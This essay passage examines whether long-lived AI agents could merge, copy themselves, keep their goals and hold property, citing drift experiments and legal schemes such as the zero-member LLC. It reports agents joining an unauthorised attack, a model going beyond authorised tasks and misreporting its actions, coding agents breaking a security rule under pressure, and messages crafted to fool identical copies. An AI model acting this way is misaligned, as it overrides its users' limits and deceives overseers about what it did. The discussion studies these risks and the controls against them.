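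AI agents that merged would create a new agent and give it all their information and property. In the simplest case, it would try to maximise a weighted average of what the original agents wanted:

U = w × U_A + (1 − w) × U_B

U_A and U_B measure how good an outcome is for agents A and B, and w is the weight they agree to give A's aims. Before handing over its property, each checks that the new agent will pursue this combination. Dai thinks this would be much easier than checking an existing agent, because both sides can watch the new one being built. After that, no employee or manager has separate aims that could cause agency costs.

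| | Human companies | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Trade | Bargaining, enforcement and missed deals every year | The same costs every year |
| Merge | The cost of merging, then agency costs every year | The cost of building and checking the new agent once |

A large one-time cost is easier to justify for an owner who expects to be around for a long time. If trading costs two agents $3 million a year and a merger costs $30 million once, the merger pays for itself after ten years, ignoring interest. A chief executive who plans to retire in five years might not bother, but an undying agent would have centuries to benefit.

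Dai concludes that any society of AI agents might voluntarily merge into a single agent. Agents that couldn't merge might rewrite their aims to match one another's, with a trusted outsider checking that each had done so. This process might stop when two groups remained, because no outsider would be left to check them.

Merging can concentrate the world's wealth in one agent even if no agent's wealth grows faster than the economy. If 60 agents each owned 1% of the world's wealth and merged, the new agent would immediately own 60%. But it would give each original agent's aims only part of the weight, so none of the 60 would get exactly what it wanted.

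The argument depends most on the check. Today's AI models do not store their aims in a separate file that another agent could read and average with its own, and nobody can yet read those aims reliably from a model's weights. Agents whose aims were easy to read and combine might have an advantage, because they could merge when others could not, but that design might make them worse at other things.

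Merging agents would also still have to bargain over w. They would have only one chance to get it right, because the agreement would permanently cover everything they owned. If each side thought it deserved 60% of the weight, they might well prefer to keep trading.

### Knowledge in different places

Copies with the same aims could still know different things. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no central planner could run an economy well, because much of what matters is known only to people on the spot. A café manager knows which customers are loyal and which supplier is usually late, and may find it hard to explain this to head office.

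AI weakens Hayek's argument in two ways, according to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*. It can turn more local knowledge into data that a company can store and send elsewhere, and it allows head office to process much more of that data. They model a head office and N local managers, and find that central ownership produces more value than local ownership if:

λ > (N / K) × (1 + α(N + 1) / (N − 1))

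K is the number of local businesses whose information head office can process. λ is the factor by which central coordination multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort, and α is the fraction of that value a manager could achieve without head office. The formula assumes that local knowledge can already be shared and that all managers are alike.

For a chain of 100 cafés with α at 0.2, if head office can keep track of only ten cafés, coordination must make effort about 12 times as valuable to guarantee that central ownership is better. If head office can keep track of all 100, making effort just over 20% more valuable is enough.

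Two examples from before modern AI support the claim that better information technology favours larger companies. In the 1980s, the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used a central computer system to tell its shops when to mix dough and when to give away samples. Between 1977 and 2007, single-shop businesses' share of American retail sales fell from about half to about a third. Neither example comes close to showing that one company could run everything.

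Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also give reasons why some decisions would remain local. AI models are worse at handling rare situations with little data, distant controllers may react too slowly, and competition law may prevent companies from combining. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect the technical obstacles to matter less as AI improves.

Local decisions do not require local ownership, however. In their model, a human manager who owns the café works harder because they keep more of the gains. A copy that shared the owner's aims would not need this incentive. It could make every decision at the café and send all the profits to the same account as the other copies. Hayek's argument is therefore a better reason to expect many decision-makers than to expect many owners.

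### Why companies do not evolve

The world is not full of institutions that only accumulate wealth, though we might expect competition to have produced this if ambitious savers grow richer than everyone else. One reason, according to Yudkowsky (2007) in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, is that companies copy themselves very badly.

Companies compete, go bankrupt and sometimes create new companies, but a new company may have little in common with its parent, because much of a company's character comes from its leaders, who can't be copied. If the resemblance is gone after about four generations, the effects of selection can build up for only that long before they fade. DNA, by contrast, is copied with roughly one error per hundred million letters in each generation, so a useful gene has time to spread through a whole population.

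Yudkowsky uses the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology, to make this precise. In its simplest form, the change in the average value of a trait equals the covariance between the trait and relative fitness:

Δz̄ = Cov(w / w̄, z)

Here z is the trait, w is fitness (how much each individual multiplies), w̄ is average fitness, and Δz̄ is the change in the average trait. Covariance measures how strongly two things rise and fall together. If tall animals have more offspring than short ones and the offspring inherit their parents' height, average height rises. If offspring differ from their parents, the equation needs another term.

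The same equation applies to wealth if we treat its growth as fitness. Suppose two groups of owners, the accumulators and everyone else, each start with half of the world's wealth. The accumulators' wealth grows at 4% a year and everyone else's grows at 2%. In the first year the covariance is about 0.005, so the accumulators' share rises by about half a percentage point. After a century of continuous growth at these rates, they have about 88%.

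This happens only if each group keeps its trait. If 1% of the accumulators' wealth passes each year to owners who save no more than anyone else, each group keeps half the wealth forever. Over a 30-year generation, that amounts to about a quarter of the accumulators' wealth going to heirs with ordinary habits. Human families could easily lose that much, which helps explain why selection has not left accumulators with nearly all the wealth.

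Exact copying could remove this leak. An AI agent that saves most of its income can make copies that save just as much, and those copies can make more. This could begin to select for agents that accumulate wealth, in a way that human institutions never experienced.

Yudkowsky was asking a narrower question, whether competition alone could produce complicated new abilities, which takes many rounds of copying with small variations. A comment under his post points out that a much simpler process can still have dramatic results. If most self-copying machines have a switch that stops them, but one machine's switch is broken, its descendants could soon outnumber the rest without becoming more complex. Accumulators would be similar, since the habit of saving already exists and only has to spread.

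Selection also needs variety. If every AI agent were a copy of the same model with the same instructions, the covariance would be zero and selection would change nothing. At present, people decide which models to copy, and a company runs more copies of a model because customers find it useful, so selection favours usefulness to people. It would favour agents that accumulate wealth only if agents could keep what they earned and use it to pay for more copies of themselves.

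Rivals could also change their own instructions to save just as much, and then patience would no longer give any one line of copies an advantage.

### Copies that sacrifice themselves

The researcher Carl Shulman thinks competition would favour groups of copies even more cohesive than a loyal company. His 2010 paper, *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, is about emulations, which are software copies of human brains. He calls a group of related emulations a superorganism if its members are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims.

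Such a group could save one worker's state when it was rested and most productive. For each short job, it could run a fresh copy from that state and delete the copy afterwards. Most people would resist deletion, but members of a superorganism would accept it. The group could also try different kinds of training on millions of copies, keep the best result and delete the rest. It could test one copy's loyalty exhaustively, then rely on other copies from the same saved state, replacing them regularly so that they did not drift.

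Shulman expects the number of emulations to grow until an average worker earns only enough to pay for the computer it runs on. A small productivity advantage could then be decisive. If ordinary emulations earn $10 an hour and spend all of it on hardware, a group that is 10% more productive can earn $11 an hour and bid up the price of hardware until the others can't afford it. The others would have to find another source of income or stop running.

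A superorganism that made up most of the population would not necessarily own most of the wealth. If its members spent everything they earned on hardware, the money would go to the hardware's owners. Shulman describes one way the group could keep some of it. If the group discovered a better way to train emulations, it could limit the number of copies it made to keep its wages from falling. Its members would hold back voluntarily, whereas an ordinary inventor would need patents and courts to stop others from making too many copies.

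Robin Hanson was not convinced by Shulman's argument. His reply, *Shulman On Superorgs*, observes that organisms and organisations share values closely on small scales but much less on large ones. A team, for example, is more united than a company, which is more united than a nation. As parts of a large system adapt to local conditions, their values may change too. Finding and correcting these differences could take a lot of resources, and even agents with identical values can coordinate badly.

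Hanson adds that a group that keeps returning to one saved copy would innovate less. Copies that had learned different jobs might be impossible to combine into one mind, and the copy that was best on average might be worse at each job than a specialist. He also thinks that property, contracts and trade would provide most of Shulman's benefits much more cheaply. An emulation could agree before its creation to stop running when it could no longer pay, just as farmers have long accepted that they may starve if their land produces too little. Hanson concludes that organisations would become somewhat larger at most.

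Hanson's objections are strongest for copied humans. Evolution has adapted people to work in loyal teams, so he expects that making them more loyal would weaken something else, such as their mental agility. Designers of AI agents would not have to start with a human mind. AI companies also sell a single general model for work as different as programming and translation, which suggests that relying on one version may be a smaller disadvantage than he expected. His point about property is harder to answer. A superorganism would still need a legal system to protect its property from outsiders, and using that system to settle matters between copies would cost little more.

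Copies can have different aims, because agents with identical weights can be given different instructions. One may be trying to sell a house for as much as possible while another tries to buy it cheaply. The AI researcher Richard Ngo argues in *AGIs as collectives* (2020) that a group of AI systems would probably pursue goals less single-mindedly than one equally capable system, because its members may have different goals. He acknowledges that competition between members could also push the group towards dangerous behaviour that none of them would have chosen alone.

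An August 2026 investigation for the research organisation METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined an unauthorised attack on another company (Mint, *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think*). Related agents therefore don't necessarily act together, though some of these agents described themselves as sacrificing themselves for the group (Mother Jones, *We're now relying on AI to police AI*, 2026).

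### The cost of sameness

Identical copies share every flaw, much as the two agents in Anthropic's shop shared many blind spots. If a fraudster finds a message that persuades one copy to send money to the wrong account, the same message may work on all the others. If the agent's weights are publicly available, the fraudster can practise on a private copy until a message works.

If 100 agents each manage an equal share of a fund, and each has a 1% chance every year of losing its whole share, the fund's chance of surviving depends on whether the agents fail together. If they fail independently, the fund loses about 1% in an average year and hardly ever more than 5%. If they are identical and fail together, it loses nothing in most years but has a 1% chance each year of losing everything. The average yearly loss is the same, but the fund managed by identical agents has only about a 37% chance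 of lasting a century.

Competition could make such flaws more common. Shulman warns that, to keep up, rivals might have to adopt a change that made emulations more productive but also more likely to go insane or change their values. The Price equation applies here too, because wealth flows to whatever is growing fastest, including agents that grow fast because they ignore a rare danger.

An agent could protect itself by using several different models, but it would then have to check that they all shared its aims, which would bring back some of the agency costs that copying had removed. The checks might still be worth paying for. If they cost 0.5% of the fund a year and removed the 1% annual risk of ruin, the fund's expected wealth would grow about half a percentage point faster.

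Many separate lines of copies could provide a different kind of protection. If 1,000 lines each had a different flaw and a 1% annual risk of ruin, any one line would be more likely than not to fail within a century, but about 370 would probably survive and could go on growing. If all 1,000 relied on the same supplier's model, however, a single flaw could ruin them together.

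## Whether AI agents would keep their goals better or worse

Copies of an agent that saves most of its income will outgrow other owners only if they keep saving, so goal drift could undo much of what copying achieves. Human founders leave written instructions, but the people who carry them out die, and their successors may read the same words differently. An AI agent can store its goals much more exactly than a founder can, but that solves only part of the problem.

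### Storage, resets and votes

A computer occasionally corrupts a digit in its memory, and over centuries such errors could add up. The standard remedy is error correction, which in its simplest form means keeping several copies of the data and using whatever most of them agree on. Finnveden and colleagues point out that the chance of random damage changing the majority falls exponentially as the number of copies grows. The same method protects calculations if several machines perform each step and pass on the most common answer. The number of machines needed for each step grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a calculation of a million steps needs about twice as many machines as one of a thousand.

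An institution could also save an AI system at its founding, as well as a document. Centuries later, it could start that system again, describe a moral problem that a new technology raises and get an answer, which nobody can get from the people who wrote the Bible. The system would not have experienced the intervening years, which might have changed its aims.

Finnveden and colleagues propose several safeguards based on this. The institution could reset AI staff with short tasks to a tested state after each one. Staff that need long experience could work under less experienced supervisors, which might not understand every decision but could stop a disastrous one. For an important decision, the institution could start several fresh copies of the original and give each the same facts in a different order. If the answers depended on the order, it would know not to trust them. It could also let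 many copies decide separately and follow the majority.

If each copy makes the wrong decision 1% of the time, independently of the others, a vote of three goes wrong only when at least two copies are wrong:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

That is about 0.03%, or one decision in 3,400. But the vote can't correct an error that all the copies share. In the table, each copy still errs 1% of the time, but some of those errors affect every copy at once.

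| Errors that all copies share | Vote of three goes wrong | Vote of eleven goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03% | Under 0.0001% |
| A tenth | 0.12% | 0.10% |
| Half | 0.51% | 0.50% |
| All | 1% | 1% |

Voting can therefore suppress random drift, but not systematic drift, in which every copy's goals move the same way. Systematic drift also builds up faster. If an agent's goals shift slightly each year in the same direction, after a century they are 100 shifts from where they began, whereas random shifts partly cancel out and typically leave them about ten shifts away.

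Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution could eliminate nearly all the internal drift it wanted to. But some of their methods, such as refusing to consider any argument that makes the copies disagree, would suit a dominant power better than an investor with rivals.

### New situations and new knowledge

Error correction ensures that a computer stores data and runs programs correctly, but an agent's goals can change even when nothing malfunctions. For example, an agent might be told to maximise a fund's value in US dollars. If the United States replaced the dollar, the agent would have to decide whether to count the new currency or keep collecting the old one. Its stored instructions would be the same either way. In an extreme case, called an ontological crisis, an agent learns that the concepts its goal depends on do not match the world at all.

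People's values change when they are hungry, grow old, come under pressure from others or hear new arguments. AI agents don't starve or age, but they still have to learn about the world, and they may respond to pressure and arguments too.

It is also hard to tell drift from sensible adaptation. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) concludes that testers have no agreed criterion for telling them apart. A military agent might depart from its original plan because new intelligence changed its priorities, which is adaptation, or because it misread its orders, which is drift.

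*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) argues that a single drift score also hides different failures. In "commitment drift", the goal disappears from what the agent is working with, like a trustee forgetting to pay a school. In "binding drift", the agent still has the goal but loses track of what it refers to, like a trustee remembering to pay but sending the money to the wrong school.

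### Separating goals from knowledge

An agent might avoid much of this if its goals sat in a separate file that learning never changed. One reader suggested to Finnveden that such an agent would keep its goals by default, without the elaborate institution of supervisors and resets. Finnveden largely agreed. Storing the file in enough places and correcting its errors would then be sufficient, and most of the discussion of institutional drift would become irrelevant. But he had mostly been imagining agents whose goals were not cleanly separated from what they learned. Humans are the only general intelligence we know, and their values seem to consist of many habits, intuitions and patterns of thought that are mixed up with everything else they know.

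Today's AI models seem closer to humans in this respect. *VISA* (2026) reports that training a model on a collection of facts to teach it knowledge also sharply changed its scores on a scale of values. The paper attributes this to the model storing knowledge and values in the same parameters.

An agent that runs on such a model has a mandate that is partly separate from what the model learns. Its operator writes the mandate as ordinary text, which does not change when the model learns something. But the model's weights determine how it interprets the text and how much the text influences its behaviour, so the agent could stop following the mandate even if the text stayed the same.

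Storing an agent's goals separately would also make them easier to change deliberately. Owners already retrain models, rewrite their instructions and replace them. If all of an agent's goals were in one file, a new owner or a thief could replace them in a few seconds. Someone who wanted an AI executor to follow their wishes after their death would have to worry about who could edit the file as well as whether it would decay. Goals spread throughout the weights would be harder to preserve as the agent learns, but also harder for an intruder to alter precisely.

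### Experiments on goal drift

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had AI models manage a simulated investment portfolio. The instructions gave each agent a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Emails and news articles then pushed it towards a competing goal, such as profit. Each step represented a quarter of a year, and each test used 20 random seeds.

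The drift score is the share of its budget that an agent invests in line with its goal in a run without pressure, minus the share it invests that way under pressure. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2. When the instructions simply stated the goal, agents told to maximise profit scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and agents told to minimise emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Telling an agent that the stated goal was its only goal reduced the drift considerably.

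In a harder test, agents had to pursue profit temporarily before returning to their main goal of reducing emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases showed no drift in 240 runs, even after 64 steps. Across the models, the agents drifted more in what they failed to sell than in what they bought.

Arike and colleagues then looked for the cause of the drift. When they replaced the temporary phase with one long, meaningless message, most of the drift disappeared, so the length of the text was probably not the cause. When they instead replaced the agent's earlier replies with gibberish, drift increased as the examples accumulated. This suggests that agents tend to repeat patterns in their past behaviour, although most of the correlations supporting this explanation were not statistically significant.

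Newer models resist the original pressure much better. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the profit test and found almost no drift over 30 steps in any model except the older GPT-4o mini. They then gave each newer model the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and had the newer model continue that run for ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash inherited the drift. Models that reason before they act did better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the original goal.

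This is the closest these experiments come to succession, because a new model takes over a job along with its predecessor's records. But the result depends on the job. In a simulated emergency room where agents ranked patients, Qwen3-235B was the only newer model that still showed notable drift after taking over from GPT-4o mini under the same kind of pressure.

Menon and colleagues also changed an agent's instructions from profit to emissions partway through a run. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to. A founder might like an agent that ignores later changes to its instructions, but if it does so because it is repeating its past behaviour, it will persist in old mistakes too.

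Drift can also have a consistent direction. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 tasks and a rule to follow throughout, and ran each test ten times. In one test, the rule told agents working on a payment program to skip a repeated security check to save time, while comments in the code urged them to put security first. GPT-5 mini followed the rule at first but broke it 100% of the time by the ninth task. When the rule favoured security and the comments favoured speed, the model resisted the pressure.

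The other two models mostly followed the rule in this test, so the problem is not universal. But voting would not help where it does occur, because by the ninth task any number of those GPT-5 mini agents would have voted to break the rule.

Saebo and colleagues think agents drift most easily towards values they learned in training. Arike and colleagues similarly found that pressure worked best when it appealed to an agent's wish to be helpful, harmless or honest. A future agent trained to have these values might try to accumulate wealth for centuries but gradually give more of it away. Some industrialists did this near the end of their lives by building libraries, but the agent might do it without approaching death.

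### How memory changes an agent

An agent's behaviour can also change while its weights stay the same. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes agents that learned from a memory of harmless household tasks. Every 20 steps, the researchers tried to make the agents misbehave and recorded how often this worked. The success rate rose sharply at first and never returned to its original level. In runs of more than 800 steps, safety continued to decline.

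*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) found that models that behaved safely without a memory sometimes behaved unsafely when they could draw on records of past tasks. The change could come abruptly after a particular incident. Both studies measured safety rather than loyalty to an assigned goal, so they are only indirect evidence about whether a fund would stick to its purpose. They suggest that an agent would need to check its memory as well as its model.

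Checking individual agents may not be enough either. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) describes conversations between simulated people with assigned values. On the stricter of two measures, only 1.9% of the people GPT-4o simulated changed their values over time. Yet repeated interactions systematically distorted the mix of values in the population. A fund that compared each agent only with its own early behaviour might therefore miss such a distortion.

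All these tests are very short compared with the life of an institution. Arike and colleagues tested agents over a little more than 100,000 tokens (pieces of words), roughly the length of a novel. Thirty simulated quarters represent seven and a half years, but the meaning of "profit" stays the same throughout. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), runs of Andon Labs' original vending-machine test exceed 20 million tokens, and the research benchmark RE-Bench allows up to eight hours.

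Agents can also fail suddenly in longer runs. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on such agents, notes that capable models made a profit in most runs of the vending-machine test, but every model had a "meltdown" in some runs and rarely recovered. These meltdowns did not clearly coincide with the agent running out of space for its recent history.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases did not drift in any of 240 runs, but even that is weak evidence about drift over centuries. If the risk of drift were 1% per run, there would still be about a 9% chance of seeing none in 240 runs. At that risk, an agent working through 100 consecutive periods, each as long as a run, would drift at least once about 63% of the time.

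### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

A newer model can be less faithful than the one it replaces. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at taking only the actions its user had authorised, but the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, did worse. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that OpenAI cancelled the model's planned October release after internal tests. The model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, and in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that it did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations.

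At least part of the problem may come from making the model more persistent. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, GPT-6.1 Astra had become less likely to stop before finishing a task. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to keep an agent within its limits while letting it push through obstacles.

An agent that exceeds its authority may still be pursuing the goal it was given, so its behavior is not quite goal drift. Similarly, a trustee might break the terms of a trust to earn a higher return. But limits on authority are also part of the founder's instructions, and an agent that misreports its actions makes any drift harder to detect.

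The episode also suggests that owners can catch such changes. OpenAI found the problem before the public release, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later. An ownerless agent would have to run such tests itself or trust a supplier to run them.

### What survives a change of model

Suppliers retire their models, so a long-lived agent may have to change its model every year or two. If the agent is its weights, it ends when the model is retired, and its successor is a different agent with the same bank account. If the agent is its mandate, memory and property, it survives the change, but it then resembles an institution that has replaced its staff.

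The change matters whichever description is correct. An agent's behaviour depends partly on its weights, and the experiments on coding agents show that values from training can override a written rule. A new model may have different values from its predecessor and interpret the mandate differently, as a new trustee might. The historical evidence about succession therefore largely applies to agents whose models are replaced.

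Small losses at each change could add up. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calculates that if each generation of an agent loses 1% of its compliance with safety rules, the agent will have lost about 40% after 50 generations. If loyalty to a founder declined at the same rate, about 63% would be gone after 100 changes of model.

This arithmetic applies only if each generation starts from the one before and nobody corrects the losses. If the agent could compare every new model with the original and reject any that differed by more than 1%, the difference would never exceed 1%, however many changes there were. A trust cannot do this once its founder and first trustees are dead.

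However, the original model has to remain available, and it might not if the agent rented it. An agent with its own copy would avoid this problem, but a model from the 2020s might struggle to judge the plans of a far more capable successor. It could perhaps recognise that the successor was giving the fund away, but not that a complicated investment would have the same result.

The agent's memory creates a similar difficulty. A new model that receives a full record of past decisions may inherit its predecessor's drift, as in the experiments by Menon and colleagues, but without any record it has to learn everything again. The agent could pass on its contracts and accounts without the old model's reasoning, but someone would have to decide what to include, and the old model would be a poor choice if it had already drifted.

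### Whether fixed goals make an owner richer

Stable goals help an agent to accumulate wealth only if accumulating wealth is one of them. The earlier example of accumulators whose wealth grows two percentage points a year faster than everyone else's shows how much this could matter. If a fraction d of the accumulators' wealth passes each year to agents that have lost the habit of saving, and none passes back, their share of all wealth approaches:

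long-run share = 1 − d / 0.02

When d is 0.1%, the accumulators eventually own about 95% of everything. When it is 1%, they own half, and when it is 2% or more, their share shrinks towards zero. A 1% chance of losing the habit at each model change would therefore make a large difference for agents that changed models every year.

Keeping other goals fixed has a less obvious effect. Francis Jackson, a Boston abolitionist who died in 1861, left $10,000 to turn public opinion against slavery and $2,000 to help people who had escaped from it. The United States abolished slavery in 1865, while his will was still being disputed in court. In 1867 a Massachusetts court applied cy-près, a doctrine that lets judges redirect a charitable gift to a similar purpose when the original one has become impossible or impracticable. The $10,000 went towards educating freed slaves in the South, and the $2,000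 towards helping poor black people in and around Boston.

If an AI executor had followed Jackson's words exactly, it would have had nothing to spend the money on. That would have done nothing for Jackson's aims, but the money could have kept growing. A fund with an obsolete purpose can therefore end up richer than one whose purpose is easy to spend money on.

A narrow purpose does not necessarily limit growth either. Beryl Buck, who died in 1975, left oil shares worth around $10 million for charitable purposes in Marin County, California, one of the richest counties in the United States. After Shell bought the oil company, the gift was worth about $260 million. The foundation that distributed the income asked a court to let it spend some of it in poorer places nearby. The court refused in 1986 because the money could still be used as Buck intended, even if it might do more good elsewhere.

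Fixed rules about how to invest are more dangerous. The newspaper owner Joseph Pulitzer, who died in 1911, forbade his trustees to sell their shares in the company that published the *New York World*. By 1931 the business was losing so much money that a New York court let them sell anyway. The court used its power to change how trustees manage a trust, a power separate from cy-près. Without it, following Pulitzer's instructions could have cost his heirs much of their inheritance.

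Benjamin Franklin's two funds had a milder version of the same problem. He told Boston and Philadelphia to lend the money to young married craftsmen who had completed an apprenticeship. As factories replaced workshops, suitable borrowers became harder to find. Boston's managers placed much of their money with an insurance company, which is probably one reason its fund ended up more than twice as large as Philadelphia's.

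An agent that wanted to grow rich would therefore do best with a fixed aim and the freedom to change how it pursued that aim. But to use that freedom, it would have to keep learning and interpret its instructions in new situations, which are two of the main ways its aim might change. The safest rules against drift could leave the agent stuck with a failing asset, as Pulitzer's trustees were until a court let them sell his newspaper, and there is no guarantee that a court would do the same for the agent.

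## Whether AI agents can stand outside the law

The New York court that let Pulitzer's trustees sell his newspaper had power over the trust because the trust existed only in law. A company is created when a government registers it, and a trust works because a court will make the trustee follow its terms. Courts also protect what these institutions own, for example by making a thief return a trust's shares. Governments can also end an institution. In 1887 Congress dissolved the corporation that held the Mormon Church's property, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1890. The church carried on, but a court-appointed receiver had taken over much of its property.

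A court can't dissolve an AI agent that has no legal existence, so the agent is beyond the power that ended the Mormon corporation. But for the same reason, it has no right to own anything and can't go to court if somebody takes its money. It therefore lacks the protection that lets institutions hold wealth for centuries.

### What AI agents can do in law today

American law does not recognise an AI system as a person, so the system can't own property, make a contract for itself or be sued. It also isn't an agent in the legal sense, because agency law requires both the agent and the principal (whoever the agent acts for) to be persons, as Powell explains in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*. When software agrees to a deal, the contract normally binds the person or company using it.

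The same goes for mistakes. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a discount after his flight. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, but in 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected this and made the airline pay.

Alexander and Caviola (2026), in *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood*, count 12 American states where legislators have introduced bills since 2022 to prevent AI from gaining legal personhood.

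| State | Stage | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Law, 2022 | Says that AI "shall not be granted personhood" |
| North Dakota | Law, 2023 | Defines "person" for reading the state's statutes |
| Utah | Law, 2024 | Forbids government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood in AI |
| Tennessee | Law, April 2026 | Excludes AI, algorithms, software and machines from "person" |
| Missouri, Ohio | Bills, 2025–26 session | Declare AI non-sentient and deny it legal personhood |
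| Kentucky | Proposal, September 2026 | Says AI is not a person and can't shield anyone from criminal liability |

Alexander and Caviola describe all four laws as bans, but Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, points out that North Dakota's legislators removed the ban from their bill and left only a definition. Tennessee's law also relies on a definition. It passed with floor votes of 93 to 2 and 26 to 6 (FastDemocracy, *HB 849*, 2025). Utah's law goes further by covering the rights of "a person other than an individual" (Utah Legislature, 2024), so a judge could not give an AI system even the limited status of a company. In its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025), the Nonhuman Rights Project asks a court to strike down Utah's law as vague and unconstitutional.

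These laws change little for now, because AI systems had no legal rights to lose. Alexander and Caviola note that the laws' main effect is to stop judges from recognising such rights in future. Some newer bills would do more. The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1769* and the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would deny AI any form of legal personhood. Bills of this type also list things AI may not do, including owning property and holding office in a company. In *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, James (2026) reports the most recent proposal.

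Argentina has moved in the other direction, though not as far as President Javier Milei suggested. In June 2026 he announced a bill for "non-human corporations" that AI could run without employees. But CNA's *Argentina's plan for AI-run companies can't avoid humans* reports that the bill requires a human administrator. Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans*, adds that a human promoter would have unlimited liability.

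iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial* reports that researchers at the University of Buenos Aires read the original text differently, as allowing AI agents to replace people on company boards. In August the governing party's leader in the Senate said the party would amend the bill to require responsible humans. A judge and a prosecutor had warned senators that courts could hold nobody responsible for a fraud without an identifiable person, according to Minuto Uno's *No hay imputación sin personas*. The bill was still before the Senate at the start of October. Even under the bill's boldest version, the company would own the property and the AI would only run it.

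### A company with no members

The law professor Shawn Bayern thinks software can already get most of the benefits of personhood by running a company. He set out the idea in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (Bayern, 2014). An LLC, or limited liability company, is an American type of company whose owners, called members, can write most of its rules. Delaware requires every director of an ordinary corporation to be human, but an LLC doesn't need directors.

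1. A person sets up an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The member adopts an operating agreement, the company's private rulebook, which makes the company do whatever a particular program decides.
3. The member transfers money to the company, and usually the program too.
4. The member resigns and leaves the agreement in force.

The LLC is now a legal person with no human owner, and the program makes all its decisions. Bayern (2019), in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law*, calls this legal personhood for software "or at least a very close surrogate of it".

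The member's resignation causes the most trouble, because many states dissolve an LLC that has had no members for 90 days in a row. Bayern argues that some states' laws would let the company continue. He also suggests that the founder could avoid the problem by creating two LLCs, making each the only member of the other, and then resigning from both. Each company would then have a member, but no human would own either.

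This would be harder in Europe. English law requires a company to have at least one human director, and Swiss law requires at least one representative who lives in Switzerland. Häusermann's *Memberless legal entities operated by autonomous systems* examines the scheme under Swiss law, and *Company Law and Autonomous Systems* (2017), by Bayern and several colleagues, considers possible versions of it under English, German and Swiss law.

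The law professor Lynn LoPucki accepts that the scheme works but argues in *Algorithmic Entities* that it greatly increases the danger from AI. LoPucki argues that software could control most types of company in most countries. A company can quickly move its registration to another state or country. Governments that register companies often don't know who controls them, and they compete for the fees, so a government that banned software-run companies might lose them to another. LoPucki expects such companies to do best in crime, where it is an advantage to have no human controller who could be sent to prison.

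Other lawyers doubt that judges would allow any of this. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, lists their reasons. His reading of the statutes may take the law too far from anything judges have dealt with before, judges may fear that robots will take over the world, or they may hold that law exists to promote human rights. Bayern rejects these objections. A more technical problem is that the uniform act that many states have copied defines an operating agreement as an agreement of the members, so a judge could reasonably conclude that the agreement stops binding a company once it has no members.

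A legislature could settle the dispute with one sentence requiring every LLC to have a human owner, either directly or through other companies. But American states competed for trust business by abolishing the rule against perpetuities, and LoPucki fears they could compete for AI-run companies in the same way. State laws on AI personhood do not rule out such companies either. Companies remain persons under these laws, and Alexander and Caviola note that the laws do not address whether a company's managers must be persons.

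Even if the scheme works, it brings the agent under the law. The company has a registered address, owes taxes and can lose a lawsuit. A bank will usually want the name of at least one human who controls the company before opening an account. A memberless company could help an undying AI agent hold shares for centuries, but officials would have the same powers over that company as over any other.

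### Ooki DAO and Tornado Cash

Two American cases concern software that its creators tried to leave without an owner. The American company bZeroX ran a program that let people trade cryptocurrencies with borrowed money. In August 2021 it handed control of the program to a decentralised autonomous organisation later called Ooki DAO, whose members voted with digital tokens. One of the founders told users that when regulators asked the founders to comply, they would be unable to do anything because they had given everything to the community.

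In September 2022 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates this kind of trading, settled with bZeroX and its two founders for $250,000 and sued the DAO for offering illegal trading. Since the DAO had no office, the CFTC delivered the court papers through a chat box on the DAO's website and a post in its online forum.

Industry groups objected that no one could sue a DAO. In December 2022 the judge decided that the DAO was an unincorporated association, a category that also covers clubs never registered with the state. The DAO did not defend itself, and in June 2023 the judge fined it $643,542, permanently banned it from trading and ordered it to close its website.

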